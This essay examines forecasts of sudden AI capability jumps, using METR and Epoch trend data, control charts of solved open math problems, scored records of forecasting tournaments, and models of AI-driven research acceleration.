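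In November 2026 METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

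This is the kind of bottleneck Shah and colleagues had in mind. A research project needs good judgement about what to study as well as good code, so a sudden gain in coding might not produce a similar gain in research.

The trend may also look different in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This difference in growth matters for detecting jumps, whereas a constant gap wouldn't, since both series would rise together. A jump on METR's tasks might therefore be smaller, or come later,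 in the work companies do.

### Changes of level and changes of slope

A new method can make a trend jump, rise faster from then on, or both. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend. The record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43.

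A change in a trend's slope can matter more than the jump that comes with it, and a forecaster who looks only for sudden jumps would miss it. When the airspeed record was rising by 129 miles per hour a year, each year put it about seven more years ahead of its old trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows both kinds of change in AI. It combines scores from many tests into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Combining tests is difficult because developers don't run every model on every test, and some tests are harder than others. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI used this formula:

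chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance. Epoch AI finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results, so it can compare two models even if they answered different questions.

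OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year among earlier non-reasoning models.

Each score has a margin of error. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans more than five months of progress, so the index can't reliably detect a jump equal to a few months of progress from one model's score.

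The two trend lines show how much of the change was a jump. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for ordinary models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The change of slope has since added much more. The table extends the old line and shows how far ahead of it later record models were:

| Model | Date | Score | Old line | Lead, in years at the old rate |
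|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 133 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 138 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 144 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 145 | 3.2 |

No single release in this period was a jump of even one year. But if the current trend continues, AI will be five years ahead of the old line in early 2028. Forecasters should therefore think a five-year lead by the end of 2028 quite likely if they measure from the old line, but very unlikely if they measure from the current one, because a five-year jump would now take 70 points, about twice the total gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5.

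Epoch AI also calculated what the next record model should score if the trend holds, with a 90% interval. These intervals work like control-chart limits, though they are narrower than Shewhart's, and about one model in ten should fall outside them by chance. For mid-September 2026, the trend value was 165.8 and the interval ran from about 162 to 171. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported that month that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 166. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in November, so later scores aren't strictly comparable with these limits.

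Under the same limits, o1-mini would have raised no alarm when it came out in 2024, because it scored 136.6 and the upper limit for ordinary models was about 137.7. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, well above a limit of 139.2. An observer at the time would have had slightly different limits, because Epoch AI fitted the old line partly to models from early 2025. Still, a control chart could probably have detected the change within a few months, although it couldn't have predicted it.

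The date and cause of the change are less certain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gave a best estimate that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Developers were also using more computing power on each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, so "reasoning models" is partly a label for several changes that happened together.

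In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted several trend shapes to early data and checked how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models did best, with the reasoning models showing a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the slope may still be increasing. On the fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, one straight line did best. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

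The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. That fits Shah and colleagues' expectation that sudden gains will be limited in scope, though both fields are broad and important. Their prediction that general capability won't make a large jump also held, because the jump was less than a year's worth of progress. But a planner who took that prediction to mean the old trend would continue would have been three years behind by late 2026. There may have been a further speed-up inside at least one company, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

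### A control chart of open mathematical problems

Progress in mathematics changed far more abruptly than either index. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026 there were 32, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The following steps turn these counts into a control chart:

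1. The baseline is the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or 68 half-years. Mathematicians resolved at most 31 of the problems in that time, an average of at most 0.46 per half-year.
2. If solutions arrive independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the average, here about 0.68.
3. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the average: 0.46 + 3 × 0.68, or about 2.5. There is no lower limit, since it would be below zero.
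4. The latest count, 32, is nearly thirteen times the upper limit.

The three-standard-deviation limit is only a rough guide when counts are this small. If the counts followed a normal distribution, a steady process would exceed the upper limit about once in 740 half-years. With an average of 0.46, a steady process would produce three or more solutions about once in 90 half-years.

The yearly count averaged at most 0.91, which gives an upper limit of about 3.8. The record before 2026 was four in one year, so that year would have counted as a signal. But a steady process with this average has a 1.4% chance of producing four or more in any one year and a 38% chance of doing so at least once in 34 years, so the record year needs no special explanation.

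The old rate doesn't plausibly explain the count of 32, because it puts the chance of 32 or more solutions in half a year at less than one in 10⁴⁶. Even if djbinder's list missed nine-tenths of the earlier solutions, the true average would be 4.6 per half-year and the upper limit about 11.

The gain would have taken at least 35 years at the old rate, but it took half a year. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a jump of at least 34 years, which would easily exceed the ten-year threshold. However, the jump is in what mathematicians and AI systems produced together, and doesn't measure AI capability directly. The 32 results also aren't independent, because a small number of AI models contributed to many of them.

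Other counts of solved problems need more care. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Mathematicians had solved some of those problems years earlier, but the website had not yet recorded the solutions. A chart of these status changes could show a jump because more people were searching old journals, even if nobody was proving theorems any faster.

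Mathematics jumped by decades even though Epoch AI's index was still on trend in mid-September, about halfway through the six months. One explanation is that the index covers released models, while companies also used stronger internal ones. Another is a threshold effect. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year, and most of 100 open problems require a score between 160 and 170. Almost none will be solved for years, and then most will be solved within about nine months, although the index never jumps.

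Shah and colleagues expected threshold effects to matter little for general capability, and one field of research isn't enough to refute that. But the example shows that a smooth index can coincide with sudden consequences. A government preparing for AI that can find security flaws, for instance, should ask how close today's systems are to the level needed to find them, as well as whether the index is about to jump.

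### What the signal establishes

The signal shows that the process that produced solutions from 1992 to 2025 has changed. In Shewhart's terms, the change has a special cause, which is easy to find here. Forecasts that use the old average are useless, and the chart doesn't give a new one. The list had only 100 problems, and at least 37 were still open in early December. If only 37 remained, solving 32 every six months would exhaust the list in about seven months.

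The signal doesn't rule out that a forecaster could have given the event a probability beforehand. The one in 10⁴⁶ is the chance of 32 solutions if the old process continued, and a forecaster also has to consider the chance that it wouldn't. Suppose that in early 2026 she gave a 1% probability to AI transforming research mathematics within the year and, if it did, thought every number of solutions from 0 to 50 equally likely for the second half of the year. She would then have given 32 or more solutions a probability of about 0.4%, or about 4% if she had started with 10% instead of 1%.

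Nearly all of that probability comes from her estimate that the process would change. She couldn't have got that estimate from the counts from 1992 to 2025, but she could have based it on other evidence, such as how quickly AI models were improving on mathematics tests. Forecasts made before the results can help show whether such estimates were any good.

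## How forecasts of sudden AI advances have turned out

In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament produced the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have known answers.

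### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six hard problems for secondary-school students. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's public record of well-known predictions, gives the score of Google DeepMind's system as 35 out of 42.

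Two writers on AI risk had made a public bet on the same event in late 2021, with their reputations as the stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to advance in sudden leaps that are hard to foresee, gave gold by 2025 a probability of at least 16%. Paul Christiano, who expected gradual and fairly predictable progress, gave it less than 8%. The table scores both men at those limits:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
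|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| Specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| Someone tossing a coin | 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The Brier score hardly separates the first two rows, although one probability is almost four times the other. It can't go above 1, however wrong a forecaster is. The logarithmic score has no such ceiling:

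logarithmic score = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are better, and each halving of the probability given to the actual outcome adds one point. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite score, which is a good reason never to give a possible surprise a prior of exactly zero.

Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result is only weak evidence for his view of progress. It was about twice as likely under his forecast as under Christiano's, so someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. Christiano did better on the contest's hardest problem. He had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving it by 2025, and the winning systems solved the other five problems but failed on that one.

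The gold medal wasn't much of a leap by the time it came, either. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points on the 2024 Olympiad, one short of gold. Traders on the play-money site Manifold at one point put the chance for 2025 at 52%, in the market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. The forecasters of 2022 had misjudged three years of fast progress, which is a different mistake from failing to predict a sudden jump. Most of the resolved forecasts about AI test only for the first kind of mistake.

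### Test scores, revenue and work

Forecasters had made the same mistake before. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June 2022. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best score was then about 7%. The forecasters' central estimate was 13%, but the best score turned out to be 50%. Their forecast for MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, was also too low. But image classifiers became resistant to deliberately altered pictures more slowly than the forecasters expected.

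The Institute's tournament asked about MATH and MMLU again, and about QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters were too optimistic on the climate questions, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

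Newer forecasts come from LEAP, a monthly survey that the Institute started in 2025. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the survey's questions.

Todd, who is on the panel, compared some of its forecasts with events. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% at the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average. AI reached 53% a year before that date.

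The panel was closer on how people use AI. Most members expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. But revenue grew faster than they expected. The superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

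Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and has long argued that powerful AI may come soon, so his list isn't a random sample. But he included his own misses, and the Institute's review found the same pattern in a fixed set of questions.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The burst of solved mathematical problems in 2026 was a jump when measured in years of progress, and several groups had made relevant forecasts. Many of these forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

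In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had answered a survey on when AI would solve an open problem of that rank. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.

A median date of 2054 doesn't mean that the researchers ruled out 2026. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, then:

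chance within t years = 1 − 0.5^(t/M)

Here M is the number of years until the median date, and when it is 29.5, the chance of a solution in the first 21 months is 4%. The formula makes the crude assumption that the chance stays constant over time, but its results can be compared with a full forecast. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) showed a median of December 2035 for AI solving a Millennium problem by itself. With that median, the formula gives about a 23% chance of a solution before 2030, and the 17 forecasters gave 26.5%.

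Other forecasters were less pessimistic than the researchers. In July 2025, traders in a small Manifold market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2029. In November 2025, the 230 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave a 38% chance that it would. The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

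Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be among the first major open problems solved with AI. In February 2026, the Manifold market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had "no proof" at 75%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, as late as July, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s.

There were also some public clues. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased Claude model had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a long-standing result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results at once, including one on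 a weaker form of the hypothesis.

Forecasters responded to the news, but not nearly enough. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the median forecast on Metaculus was 2035 only days before the proof. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. By the formula above, a median nine years away implies a chance of just under 1% for the last six weeks of 2026. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters actually expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, because many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date.

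*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. That is a logarithmic score of 3.3, better than either tournament group's score on the Olympiad. Claude did far worse when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05%, for a score of 11, and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. According to Mowshowitz, its biggest mistake was overlooking the possibility that the person was asking because a proof already existed.

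A proof existed before the public knew of it. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude, dated the last step to 16 November and announced the result on the 20th. During those four days, he would have been right to give a probability near 100%, while a Metaculus user could reasonably have given one near 1%. Keynes would not have found this odd, since the two had different evidence.

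Prediction markets moved abruptly after the announcement. Williams printed a chart of one market on the hypothesis and remarked that he didn't need to mark the date. The price of a bet that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 also rose, from 5% to over 50% in about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it can quickly check.

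A move from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. To justify it, a trader would have to think the Riemann proof was 19 times as likely if someone was about to settle P versus NP as if nobody was. That could be true if only an extraordinary advance in AI could have produced the proof. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, though he also thought the old price had been too low. He thought the market's prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low to be consistent with its price for 2028.

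Prices in small markets can break the rules of probability. In December 2025, the Manifold market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* put a solution before 2032 at 65% and one before 2033 at 63%. Anyone could have made a sure profit by selling the first bet and buying the second, but with only 19 traders and play money, nobody had done so.

### Which way the errors run

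Most of these forecasts were too low. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI risks, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat this as a general hazard because capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. However, Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

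People who make bold public predictions tend instead to expect advances too early. Of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Todd judged that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

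Part of the apparent bias towards slowness comes from how questions about dates get settled. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events an even chance of happening by 2030, and four have happened by 2026. Only those four have resolved, and all came before her median date. The other 16 are still open, so any that turn out late can't be counted yet. The Olympiad and Riemann forecasts have this problem. Forecasts of test scores on a fixed date avoid it and were also too low, so the bias since 2021 is probably real.

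Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable given his uncertainty, but it was bound to be too low if the faster trend continued. He also misread how test scores rise. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to almost 20%, but he had treated it as comparable to going from 10% to 12%.

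He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. The panel as a whole shows less sign of improvement. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

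A forecaster can look for bias before outcomes are known by checking which way she revises her forecasts. If she gives a jump a 10% chance today but expects to give it 20% next month, today's forecast is too low. She can expect her forecast to change, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, must balance. For example, a 10% forecast is consistent with a 20% chance of rising to 30% and an 80% chance of falling to 5%, because these average 10%.

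The results are mixed on this test too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their expected dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The LEAP panel moved in one direction, raising its estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040 between summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale whose top level is the rise of humans, the superforecasters went up by 0.39 of a level and the experts by 0.20. The superforecasters had started lower and had the poorer record on AI, so it makes sense that they raised their estimates more.

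### Whether some forecasters are better than others

Some people consistently choose better probabilities than others, which they couldn't do if every number were as good as any other. In forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the top 2% of forecasters each year. About 70% of those forecasters stayed in the top group the next year, compared with the 2% expected from luck alone.

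Later contests between people and AI systems also show lasting differences. Metaculus has repeatedly matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 8.9 to 20 points per question in four contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and that three of those leads were statistically significant. The lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, when it was no longer significant. Selecting the best bots made a large difference, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

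These results, like Samotsvety's record, are only weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters and the specialists did about equally well across all subjects, and both were far more accurate than members of the public. The gap between the typical participant and the public was about as large as the gap between a student in the middle of a class and one near the bottom 3%.

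The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI. If the four outcomes in the table of test scores were independent, multiplying their probabilities would make them 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But a single surprise, that larger language models kept improving quickly, may have produced all four. In that case the results count as little more than one observation, which favours the specialists by a factor of two to four.

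The typical forecaster in either group didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. A rule that never predicts a jump will score well in every year without one, but it can't warn planners of jumps.

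The Institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises a similar problem for AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody yet knows how quickly their advantage fades on unusual ones, such as what would happen if some other event came first.

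### How much a score can detect

A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to each of 50 independent events expects one of them to happen on average. If the true chance is 10%, about five will. Five or more would happen in only about one in 300 such sets of events if 2% were right, so five would be strong evidence against her forecasts. The test can also miss her error, because at a true chance of 10% there is still a 3% chance that no more than one event happens.

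Questions about AI aren't independent, which changes the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a breakthrough that would give each of the 50 events a 40% chance, and that none of them can happen without it. The correct probability for each event is still 2%, because 5% of 40% is 2%. But even if the forecaster gives every event that probability, her forecasts will look too high 19 times out of 20, when nothing happens, and far too low one time in 20, when about 20 of the events happen.

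Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent questions a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of any two. In the example ρ is 0.39, so the 50 questions are worth 2.5. Writing 500 questions would raise that only to 2.6:

| Correlation between questions | Worth of 50 questions | Worth of 500 questions |
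|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.39 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

More questions about the same period therefore add little evidence. Forecasts need to cover different periods, with different causes of surprise, and the record of AI forecasting is only a few years long. The run of low forecasts since 2021 includes several rounds with different participants, which is better evidence than a single round, but they may all reflect one long surprise about how well existing methods would work.

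A forecast's score also depends on how the question is worded. The LEAP question required only that AI "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem (LEAP, 2025). The Metaculus question with a median of 2035 required an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude on his proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released 17 million lines of code for a computer to check, so the proof counts for the LEAP question but, so far, not for the Metaculus one.

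Sometimes a published percentage isn't a probability. Another LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI and asked what share of panellists would choose each in December 2030 as the best match for events. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the answers needn't be probabilities. One person might be certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will. Both would answer 30%, but only the second has given the scenario a probability.

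The largest gap in the record is that forecasts can be scored only on questions someone wrote. No one writes a question about a jump no one imagined, so failing to predict it can't count as a miss. A forecaster may therefore have an excellent record on listed events while failing to anticipate others. Questions about the size of a jump, whatever its cause, would partly fill this gap, but they are rare, so most of the evidence is about named events and the speed of known trends.

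### Forecasts that are still open

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

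Taking the 80% into account, the experts' figures amount to a probability of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with each other. Even a spread this wide rules out some bets. Someone who holds it should refuse an even bet that such AI will arrive by 2035, and should also refuse to bet heavily that it will never come.

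The two groups' medians are only three years apart, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because people who read the same news can make the same mistake. Both groups' forecasts were too low in 2022. The groups also answered before most of the mathematical results of 2026, so their figures may already be out of date.

The gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project is much wider. Lifland and colleagues at the project gave a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The panel gave 20% by 2039, so its probability for a date before 2028 can't be higher than that. The two definitions differ, and the project's forecast came a few months later. But those differences can hardly explain the whole gap, so at least one group is probably far wrong.

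One of the panel's forecasts, on when an AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, should resolve sooner. The median expert expected this by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was on track. If AI improved from METR's May result at the pace his forecast implies, it would reach eight hours in spring 2027.

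The 2022 tournament also has questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and specialists gave it 9%. If he does, the groups' logarithmic scores will be 6.6 and 3.5. If he doesn't, they will be 0.01 and 0.14, which will barely distinguish the groups.

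## Forecasts from models of AI speeding up AI research

Forecasters disagree most about the date of one possible jump, a rapid acceleration once AI systems do most AI research. I. J. Good, who published the work behind the Good–Turing estimate, wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". The jump is therefore not an unforeseen special cause, but it has never happened, so forecasters have no track record to use. Instead, they write equations for how it would work, guess a range for each unknown quantity, and run the calculation thousands of times with different values.

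### When the feedback loop speeds up

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of computer chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, stresses in its explainer *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that this feedback loop produces accelerating growth only under certain conditions.

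The outcome depends on a number that modellers call r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are now at work, so it takes only about 0.7 times as long. In general:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

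If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |

If software used to double once a year, then with r at 2 it would be about a year and a half ahead of its old trend after two and a half years, and more than five years ahead only eight or nine months later, without needing any single breakthrough. With r at 0.5, progress gradually slows, even though AI does all the research.

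When r is 2, the formula also gives infinitely many doublings in the first 41 months. That is impossible, so modellers have to add a limit on how efficient software can become.

### How large and how fast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the moment when AI can do all AI research. They asked how many years of progress, at the recent rate, would then happen within one year. Their main inputs were:

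| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| How much full automation speeds up software progress at first | 2 to 32 times |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| How much more efficient software can become | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times |

They also allowed for the fact that two researchers working side by side achieve less than one researcher working twice as long.

The simulations gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. By AI Impacts' formula, those are jumps of more than two and more than nine years. To illustrate a million-fold gain, Davidson and Houlden cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that it might turn 30,000 AI systems as good as top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

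The 60% figure depends heavily on the range chosen for r. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which puts 58% of it above 1, where progress accelerates. A range of 0.2 to 1.8 would have put only 27% above 1. The 58% and 60% are close partly by coincidence, because a large initial speed-up can fit three years of progress into one even if progress then slows down.

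The evidence for the inputs is thin. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) found that data on past algorithms are compatible with an r high enough for acceleration. But those data come from human researchers and cover a small part of the range that the simulations explore. Estimates of the limit on software efficiency came from asking various people to guess. In a discussion of the paper, Davidson called those estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. He and Houlden described the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and had little confidence in its specific numbers.

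### The AI Futures Project's model

Davidson and Houlden's model does not forecast when full automation will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, covers the path from AI that helps programmers, through full automation of coding, to superintelligence. At release, it put full automation of coding three to five years later than the Project's earlier models had, in large part because the modellers had come to expect less of a speed-up from AI before that point.

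A central input is research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. If AI progress improves taste quickly enough, the improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of the research, and progress accelerates without further help. This happened in 38% of simulations with Eli Lifland's settings. The median simulation took five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo both expected a faster takeoff than their equations produced. Lifland estimated two years, and Kokotajlo estimated a year and a half.

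The modellers originally forecast the date of automated coding by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which can change the predicted date enormously.

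They now prefer to extrapolate uplift minus one, where uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months.

Uplift is hard to measure, however. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people answer such questions inaccurately. Controlled trials, in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without, have also become less reliable, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

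METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032, and in most of its simulations AI became between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. The simpler model left out the full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, so omitting them delayed very powerful AI in the forecasts but did not prevent it. The model did assume, though, that computing power and algorithms would keep improving at current rates.

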